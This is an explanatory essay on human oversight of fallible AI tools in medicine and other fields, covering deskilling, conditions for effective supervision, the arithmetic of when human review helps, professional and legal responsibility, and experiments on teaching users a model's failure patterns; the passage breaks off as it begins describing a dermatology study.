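# Human responsibility and supervision when experts use AI tools with known deficits

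## What it takes to supervise a fallible tool and to be responsible for it

Human supervision of AI, which laws and guidelines usually call human oversight, means that a person watches or checks a tool's output and has the power to correct it, reject it or stop the tool. Doctors, lawyers, programmers, pilots and military officers now do this as an ordinary part of their jobs. The tools they supervise are useful but also fail, often in ways that are already documented. Scholars of engineering psychology, philosophy and law have long studied what a supervisor can achieve under those conditions and what others may fairly blame them for.

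*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a radiologist who looks for bleeding on a head CT scan. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. Suppose the tool is right on nine scans in ten, and its manual warns that it tends to miss thin bleeds close to the skull. The warning makes this a known deficit, meaning a documented weakness that the user can look up. It is also a failure pattern, a describable kind of case on which the tool is wrong unusually often. When the radiologist decides against the tool, she overrides it.

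A widespread view is that skilled people should use tools whose failures they understand, and should answer for the outcome. In January 2023, Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI policy, put this view into a flowchart that Royal Roads University shares with its students. According to the copy in Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy*, a person who needs a true answer may use ChatGPT only if they have the expertise to verify the output and will take full responsibility, "legal, moral, etc.", for the errors they miss. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose member boards license and discipline doctors in the United States, adopted much the same rule for medicine. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) tells doctors to know a tool's design, training data and outputs well enough to assess its reliability.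 It also holds the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm.

The radiologist can know that the tool misses thin bleeds and still not see that it has missed one on the scan in front of her. This is a problem for this principle, because making experts answer for the outcome seems fair on the assumption that understanding the tool lets them catch its mistakes.

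### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is hard because a failure calls for unusual actions and more skill than average, yet automation has removed the routine work that kept the operator's skills in practice. Control skills decay without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people retrieve best what they use often. This loss is usually called deskilling. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators,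 which the next generation would never acquire.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more awkward problem is that the computer has the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, which leaves the operator without a clear standard for judging them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

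Not all of this applies to the radiologist. Every scan requires a decision from her, so she isn't just monitoring a display, and Bainbridge noted that operators do spot odd values in the variables they use for their own work. She may also have minutes where a pilot has seconds, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure. The loss of practice does apply, at least if she lets the tool read the scans and only glances at the results.

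*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need to keep their skill when they use a fallible tool. In the model, people gain skill when they work on a case that the tool fails on, and lose it when they leave a case to the tool. If the tool's failure rate is π, the speed of learning is φ and the speed of forgetting is γ, the share of cases that people must work themselves to hold their skill steady is γ/(φπ + γ). When learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, that share is 50% for a tool that fails on one case in ten and 91% for a tool that fails on one in a hundred. The paper's estimate for radiology is also above 90%.

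These alarming figures depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. *The Institutional Window* also shows that, without this assumption, the required share still rises with the tool's reliability unless a correct answer teaches exactly as much as a failure. But the effect becomes small. If a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, the same numbers give required shares of about 15% and 17%. How much Bainbridge's irony matters in practice therefore depends on how much people learn from routine checking, which no model can determine.

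### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, take the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold. A driving instructor sitting beside a learner, for example, has to meet all four.

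The instructor needs power over the outcome, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. A second brake pedal provides it, unless the cable is broken. Sterz and colleagues give the equivalent cases of a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the supervisor's actions by default.

A supervisor also needs access to the relevant facts, or epistemic access. A driving instructor, for example, must see the road and should know that learners forget to look over their shoulder before changing lanes. This knowledge can be imperfect, as long as it is enough to tell when to act and what to do.

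Self-control means being able to decide on an action and then carry it out. A driving instructor who has not slept may see a lorry and still react too late. Boredom can have the same effect on a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles when the job is so uneventful that any normal person's attention would wander.

Finally, the instructor must have fitting intentions, meaning he must want to prevent an accident. An instructor who would rather finish a phone call than watch the road does not meet this condition, even if he has his own pedals. Sterz and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a racist supervisor of a university admissions system deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

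All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough varies with the job. The radiologist has the power to change the report and presumably wants to get it right. Her self-control depends on how many scans she must read in a morning. Her access to the facts is the weakest of the four, because the manual covers thin bleeds in general but has no information about this patient.

She also does not control most of these conditions. The organisation that makes the tool (the developer) decides what the screen shows her, and the organisation that puts it to use (the deployer) decides how long she has to look. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew up a similar list (knowledge, observation, control and intervention) from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. They object to designs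 that treat a pause button as oversight, because the button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it.

### When review improves on the tool

Even a supervisor who meets all four conditions will make some mistakes, and her mistakes count as well as the tool's. A little algebra shows what follows. Let the tool be right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. The final answer is right if the tool was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the tool was wrong and the reviewer put it right:

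joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review beats the tool alone only if this exceeds *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, or

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs per wrong output. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the tool's errors (*c* = 0.5) and makes 3% of its correct answers wrong (*f* = 0.03), and that she works first with a good tool and then with a better one.

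| Per 1,000 cases | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 5 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 27 | about 30 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.923 | 0.965 |
| Ratio *c*/*f* needed to beat the tool | 9 | 99 |

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a tool's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers, a ratio of about 17. She raises accuracy from 90% to 92.3% with the first tool, but lowers it from 99% to 96.5% with the second. Her review improves accuracy only when the tool is right less than about 94% of the time. To break even with a tool that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors can spoil no more than about one correct answer in 200. The reviewer and the second tool together are still more accurate than the reviewer and the first, but less accurate than the second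 tool alone.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine. If a missed bleed does ten times the harm of a false alarm, and the tool's errors are missed bleeds while the reviewer's are false alarms, the required ratio at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to 9.9 and her review is worthwhile again. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a human check is worthwhile.

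Perfect review would mean *c* = 1 and *f* = 0. The term "appropriate reliance" describes this ideal of following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, lowers *c*, while excessive distrust raises *f*. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious will probably raise both *c* and *f*. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out a faint signal against noise. In such tasks, a person who lowers the threshold for raising an alarm catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. Only better evidence about which outputs are wrong improves *c* without raising *f*.

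Ordinary expertise may not supply that evidence. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses correctly 90% of the time, checked by doctors who are right 80% of the time. If the diagnosis is a yes or a no, the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and she overrides it whenever they disagree, then *c* is 0.8, *f* is 0.2, and the pair is right 80% of the time, the same as the doctor working alone.

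In-Mind reports that human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of an AI's decisions in tasks where the AI is better than people. It draws on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, when the tools were weaker than today's. The results in medicine look somewhat better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, although teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

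*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two leading candidate answers. This raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, where people needed to correct it, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

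### Why a better tool is harder to supervise

The table kept *c* and *f* fixed while the tool improved, but in practice *c* is likely to fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research finding that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of targets when targets are rare. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work when a system is reliable, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness.

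Checking also takes time and effort, and the amount needed to find out whether one output is correct is its verification cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a worked example in which a reviewer checks a draft containing company figures. Each lookup takes three minutes, nine lookups are enough to find any error, and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and could save 600, so it is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer in the experiment was an AI model, which switched from checking nothing to checking everything near that rate. Its behaviour is not evidence about people, but the arithmetic applies to anyone. A sensible reviewer would check every draft if 10% contained errors but would stop checking if only 1% did, and the remaining errors would go through.

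An employer could pay people to check more carefully, but the price rises as the tool improves. Suppose a hospital pays a bonus for every correct report, and careful checking catches half the tool's errors while careless checking catches none. If the tool errs on 10% of cases, careful checking raises accuracy by five percentage points. If it errs on 1%, careful checking adds only half a point, so the bonus must be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version: if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton School. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that a rational manager might delay adopting a better tool, let it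 run unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged.

Wharton's summary also describes a solution, which is the best argument for the principle. Oversight is less demanding when the tool is weak in predictable places. The tool that is right 99% of the time makes 10 errors per 1,000 scans. If 8 of them fall among 50 scans of a recognisable kind, such as those with something odd near the skull, the tool is right only 84% of the time within that group, and the ratio needed to beat it is about 5. The reviewer with *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.03 easily exceeds that. If she reviews only those 50 scans, she corrects four errors and spoils about one correct answer, and joint accuracy rises to about 0.993. With the same skill, she lowered accuracy when she reviewed every scan. Knowing about a failure pattern helps her if she can recognise it on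 sight and it contains most of the errors. A general statement that the tool is 99% accurate, or that it sometimes makes mistakes, doesn't help her choose which scans to review.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist agrees with the tool, and the patient dies. The question "Who was responsible?" then has at least four meanings.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the death. The tool's output and the radiologist's signature both did, and the hospital's decision to give her forty scans an hour may have too. A cause does not have to be a person, and contributing to the death does not by itself put someone at fault.

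Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Most philosophical accounts set a control condition and a knowledge condition, which require that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered and knew enough about what was at stake. Sterz and colleagues draw the first three of their conditions (power, access to the facts and self-control) from such accounts, and so describe an effective supervisor as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This is a problem for anyone who appoints a supervisor mainly to have someone to blame. If the radiologist had no means of seeing the error, her supervision was ineffective and, for the same reason, she does not deserve the blame.

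But ignorance and inattention do not always excuse a person. A radiologist who skipped the training on thin bleeds did not know about them, but she should have. One who arrives drunk lacks self-control when she needs it, and we blame her for the drinking. In both cases we blame her for an earlier choice that she made with knowledge and control. We cannot blame her in this way if her attention failed because the job would have dulled anyone's. The earlier choice was then her employer's, and Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk. In some cases nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. In others, an operator who had little control over the system gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for such operators.

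Professional responsibility is what a person owes under the rules of their occupation, and someone who breaks those rules may lose their licence. The FSMB policy says that following an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall outside the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. Doctors need reasons either way, but the burden is a little heavier on those who disagree with the tool. That difference could matter, because Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify every override may stop overriding even when they should. The policy explains that it focuses on doctors because state medical boards regulate physicians and have no authority over the tools.

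Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it in law. It need not coincide with moral blame, and Sterz and colleagues caution against equating the two. The two branches of law that matter most here are negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, the patient's family must show that the radiologist's conduct fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done, and that this caused the death. A hospital can be negligent too, for example in how it chose the tool or trained its staff. To establish product liability, the family must show that the tool had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the death. Under strict product liability, they do not have to prove that the maker was careless, although American courts often ask what was reasonable when they judge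 a design or a warning.

A known deficit tends to shift liability towards the user. The developer that printed the warning about thin bleeds can defend itself against a claim that it failed to warn, and the radiologist who read the warning can no longer claim not to have known. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most American states even let the manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A warning is not a complete defence, since the family can still argue that a safer design was available.

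Negligence law is in one respect less strict than the principle that experts should answer for the outcome. If competent radiologists catch half of the tool's errors, a radiologist who catches half has met the standard of care and is not negligent merely because she missed the rest. Under the principle, read literally, she answers for those errors too, which amounts to strict liability for the user. Strict liability can be justified, chiefly because it gives the person who bears it a motive to prevent harm, but only when that person is able to prevent it.

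Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, made roughly this objection in May 2024. He complained, Law360 reported, that the FSMB would make physicians "solely liable", rather than whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. But the policy's phrase was "ultimately responsible", which leaves room for others to share responsibility, though the FSMB's members cannot make a developer do so. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) likewise protests that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. FSMB (2026) has set up a workgroup to revisit its guidance, with particular attention to AI tools that perform clinical work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

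## Experiments that teach people where a model fails

The principle that experts should answer for their tools assumes that knowing where a tool fails leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption by letting people discover a model's failure patterns through use, or by describing the patterns to them, and then measuring how well they decide when to follow the model. The early experiments used simulated or now obsolete models, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their findings about people are more likely to still hold.

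### Learning a model's errors from experience

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game to study how people form a mental model of when a tool works and when it fails. Players labelled box-like objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI assistant named Marvin. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong on every blue square. A player who did not trust a recommendation could choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

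Accepting a correct recommendation earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. A player who accepted every recommendation would break even, earning $3.20 on the 80 correct ones in every 100 and losing $3.20 on the 20 wrong ones. A player who had worked out the rule and chose "compute" for every blue square would keep the $3.20.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it also failed on objects the old one had labelled correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

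The payments show how a better tool can do this. Suppose the new version's 15 errors per 100 objects all fall outside the old pattern and a player sticks to the old rule. She accepts 80 recommendations, 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns 20 cents instead of $3.20. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted all 100 would earn $1. So outdated knowledge of a tool's failures can be worse than no knowledge. This is an extreme case. Players in the experiment recovered because they found out after each object whether they had been right, which let them learn the new rule.

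Few workplaces give feedback this quickly, and few tools fail according to such a simple rule. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, paired people with an AI helper in a version of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Although the participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, many held badly mistaken ideas about how the helper would behave. Playing alongside it did not measurably correct those ideas, but explanations of its past decisions did, and they also improved joint performance. The same team had found a harder problem in earlier work on an Atari game. Their agent seemed to play cleverly, but its score collapsed after trivial changes to the board because it had memorised good moves for particular situations. It had no general strategy, so nobody could have taught users a rule for when it would fail.

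People adjust to how often a tool fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it on a task worth 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Whether the errors had occurred on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. But lower trust in every answer does not help a supervisor choose which ones to reject.

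### Telling people the patterns

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed people warnings alongside the relevant cases instead of having them learn where the AI fails. They recruited 225 people online for three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone and a second saw an AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and, whenever the case was of a kind the AI handled badly, a short "behavior description", such as that the AI was only 20% accurate on such cases.

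The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers controlled its mistakes. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI made one error on the 20 ordinary cases and seven on the other ten, which came from two groups where it was weak. For hotel reviews, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. On satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, the difference was not significant. But the group with descriptions was not significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the AI's answers in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is unclear how much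 the descriptions contributed.

The descriptions helped with some kinds of case but not others. On woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed this harm. Participants could tell the two birds apart once they had a reason to look. On hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the flagged cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. People working alone were right on only 56% of reviews, little better than chance. Because a review is either fake or genuine, someone who reversed the AI's answer would have been right on seven of the ten flagged reviews, but the results give no sign that participants did this.

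The improvement on reviews came instead from the cases without a warning. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions led people to rely more on the AI in those cases. A warning on some cases seems to have reassured people about the rest. This worked well because the AI was right on 95% of the cases without a warning, but the same reassurance would be dangerous if the list of warnings were incomplete.

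Someone has to find the patterns before people can be taught them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm searched for groups of similar cases on which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model then described each group in words. Participants learned the descriptions in a short training session, called onboarding. For each group, they tried one example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description with advice to use or ignore the AI on such cases. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people had to describe the patterns themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed better.

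The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the image model alone was right 79.0% of the time. People who used the model without training scored 77.2%, and those who used it after training scored 82.6%. This difference was statistically significant, though only narrowly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

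The second task used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with answers from GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The training had no effect. People scored 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence reason for each answer, and these reasons often showed that the answer was doubtful, so people already had some of the information that the training provided. Second, the model was much better than the participants, who scored only 52.8% on their own. People and model were about equally good on the photographs and could make up for each other's weaknesses, but on the exam questions a person who rightly ignored the model often had no better answer.

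### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the teaching had failed with a language model. They divide the process into four stages:

1. Researchers take a model and a set of questions with known answers, and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
2. An automatic method describes in words what many of the wrong ones have in common.
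3. The researchers turn each description into a guideline, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, and people practise applying it.
4. A user study measures whether the teaching worked.

A fault at any stage could make the whole process look useless. The model's errors might have no pattern, the method might describe the pattern badly, people might not learn it, or the study might measure the wrong thing.

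To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two quantities:

coverage = wrong cases within the pattern / all the model's wrong cases

error ratio = wrong cases within the pattern / right cases within the pattern

A hypothetical model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 60 cases that fit a certain pattern. The pattern's coverage is 30/100, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1. If an expert who is right 80% of the time takes over these 60 cases, she makes about 12 errors where the model made 30, and the total falls from 100 to about 82.

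A pattern's error ratio and its coverage of the errors trade off against each other. A pattern as vague as "complex problem solving" may cover most of the errors, but it also includes so many right answers that the warning is of little use. A very narrow pattern can have a high error ratio but cover almost none of the errors. How high each must be depends on the stakes. A doctor, for example, may want to know about a pattern in which only one case in four goes wrong.

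Stringham and colleagues first checked whether such patterns exist. They used MMLU, which groups questions by subject, and MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems that its makers had sorted by the skill each requires. They counted a subject or skill as a failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, together covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, covering 11.2% of its errors.

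So at least these models had error patterns that users could be taught. But a user who had learned GPT-4o's single pattern would still have had no warning about 89% of its errors. A lower threshold would cover more errors, but users would have more patterns to remember and would get more false alarms. This is another way a better tool can be harder to supervise, because its remaining mistakes may be too scattered for a short list of warnings to cover.

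The second stage turned out to be weak. Stringham and colleagues compared four automatic methods by how well they recovered patterns the researchers already knew about. Another language model scored the match from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. The simplest method, showing GPT-4o all the wrong cases and asking what they had in common, had average scores from about 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The method from Mozannar and colleagues never scored above 3.25, and descriptions with a score of 3 often left out something essential. Participants in the 2023 experiment may therefore have learned inaccurate descriptions.

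### Why better predictions may not mean better answers

Even so, those descriptions helped people predict when the model would fail. Stringham and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with the same descriptions, but asked participants whether they would use the AI for each question instead of having them answer it. After the training, 18 of the 20 participants predicted failures better, and the average improvement was large relative to the differences between people. Participants without a graduate background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with one improved by 11.

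This was a small study of people the researchers knew, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the training, and there was no control group, so some of the gain may come from thinking about a question twice. Still, people improved almost only in subjects the descriptions mentioned, which suggests that the teaching had an effect. It also made predictions worse in some subjects. The share of correct predictions fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions where they didn't fit.

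Predicting a failure requires only that a person recognise the pattern. To improve the final answer, she must also do better than the model on the cases she takes away from it. In the example with 1,000 cases, the result depends on who takes over the 60 cases in the pattern:

| Who decides the 60 cases | Errors among the 60 | Total errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 30 | 100 |
| A person right 80% of the time | 12 | 82 |
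| A person right 50% of the time | 30 | 100 |
| A person right 30% of the time | 42 | 112 |

All three people have learned the pattern equally well, so they would get the same score for predicting failures. The number of errors each person avoids is the number of cases in the pattern multiplied by the difference between the model's error rate and their own. Here that is 60 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 18 for the first person, zero for the second and −12 for the third.

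On exam questions, many participants were probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. A model with an error ratio of 0.5 is still right on two thirds of the cases in the pattern. Participants in the 2023 experiment answered about half the questions correctly when they worked alone. If they did no better than that within the pattern, following a warning not to use the model would have led them to answer fewer questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help users who know they should not use a model but can't do the task without it.

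Applying the pattern too broadly also causes errors. Suppose the expert who is right 80% of the time also takes over 60 ordinary cases because she wrongly thinks they fit the pattern. She gets 20% of them wrong, while the model would have gotten about 7% wrong, so total errors rise from 82 to about 90. If she did this with roughly 140 ordinary cases, she would lose everything she had gained from knowing the pattern.

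Even when she applies it perfectly, 82 errors remain, and 70 of them lie outside the pattern, where the warning gives her no reason to look. The tool has a known deficit, but these 70 errors are not part of it. Holding her responsible for all 82 because she had read the warning would ignore this difference.

All this favours skilled users, as the principle does. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied volunteers who looked for blocked blood vessels in videos of mouse brains. Highly proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow the AI. Novices improved with its help but did not reach its level of accuracy. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI, and some of them became less accurate with its help.

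*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar difference for speech translation. Users with fluent or intermediate language skills learned over time what kinds of error to expect, but those with only basic skills struggled. A transcript of the speech, which users can check the translation against, helped them understand the system's errors. Highlighting suspected errors in the output encouraged users to rely on it too much, and the highlights are themselves further output that users have to trust.

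### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Hardly any of these participants were professionals making decisions that affected other people. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study some who were. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from the home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

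For a time, the tool calculated some scores incorrectly because live database queries returned zeros in place of the correct values from a family's record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. Most were the same or close. The cases where they differed show how experienced staff respond to wrong advice.

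The tool influenced the workers, who had investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory before its arrival and investigated 71% afterwards. But they also used their own judgment. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30% of the others. Later visits support these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

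Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, a modest difference in the right direction. Some of the mislabelled cases may have deserved an investigation anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of reports overall. For scores lower on the scale, there was no clear sign that workers recognised overestimates.

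The workers apparently did not know about the fault, so they had no failure pattern to apply. But they had information about each family that had not reached the tool. They heard the call itself, which was not among the tool's inputs, and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the tool was reading zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that this access was a key reason for the result, along with the time to use it and the workers' earlier experience of making these decisions without a score. The researchers could not test these explanations because they were studying past decisions. They also ask whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well, which is a new form of the worry about deskilling.

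A reviewer who knows a tool's pattern of errors knows which outputs to doubt. If she has independent evidence about the case, she can also find the right answer. The screeners caught many errors without knowing the tool's deficit, while participants in the hotel-review task knew the deficit and could not correct the errors. Giving staff time to consult the original records is more useful than giving them a list of the tool's weaknesses.

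### How long a learned pattern stays valid

A description of a model's failures applies only to the version tested. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the risk of updating a model with a doctor who uses a tool to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The tool is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She does not know this and keeps trusting the tool for them.

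A compatibility score measures this problem as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It equals 1 if an update introduces no new errors. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee a high score. When the researchers retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. But its compatibility score was only 0.40, which means it made errors on 60% of the cases that the old version had got right.

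Recent language models have the same problem, though often to a smaller degree. A negative flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong after an update. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some updates of older models, and more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab gave successive models the same instructions for judging how relevant a passage was to a search query. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, agreement with human judges rose, but the newer model got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly.

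If an update makes a tool fail on even a small percentage of the cases it used to get right, those failures can make up a large share of its remaining errors. Suppose a tool improves from 100 errors per 1,000 cases to 80, but now fails on 5.7% of the 900 cases it used to get right. About 51 of the 80 errors are then new, and a user's experience with the old version would not have prepared her for them.

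It is also hard to tell from outside which answers have changed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict negative flips in small open models. The flips were not simply the cases that were hardest for the old model. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signals often improved the predictions on harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every update. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies do not provide when they offer their models only as an online service.

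A professional may not have long to learn a new version. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers also change the models behind an online service without changing the version name, so a user may not know that her knowledge is out of date. She may not notice the difference while using the system, either. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

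Teaching people again after an update is easier than testing the new version and rewriting the warnings, which someone must do first. Participants in the study by Stringham and colleagues completed both tests and the training in at most an hour and a quarter. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers send out new descriptions with each update. Bansal and colleagues propose training new versions with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make, and found that developers could often gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy. Both remedies depend on the developer, but an organisation that deploys a model can test each update on its own cases. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards. Such checks can find a new failure only if the test cases include examples of it.

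## Doctors shown an AI's answer

Researchers have also run trials with doctors, who can usually answer the question without the tool and so can weigh its answer against their own. The most detailed account of how they do this is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries.

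The physicians used an assistant called CORA. It searches dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook, searches again if the first results fall short, and passes the ten best passages to a language model, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is a popular safeguard against invented facts because users can check an answer against its sources.

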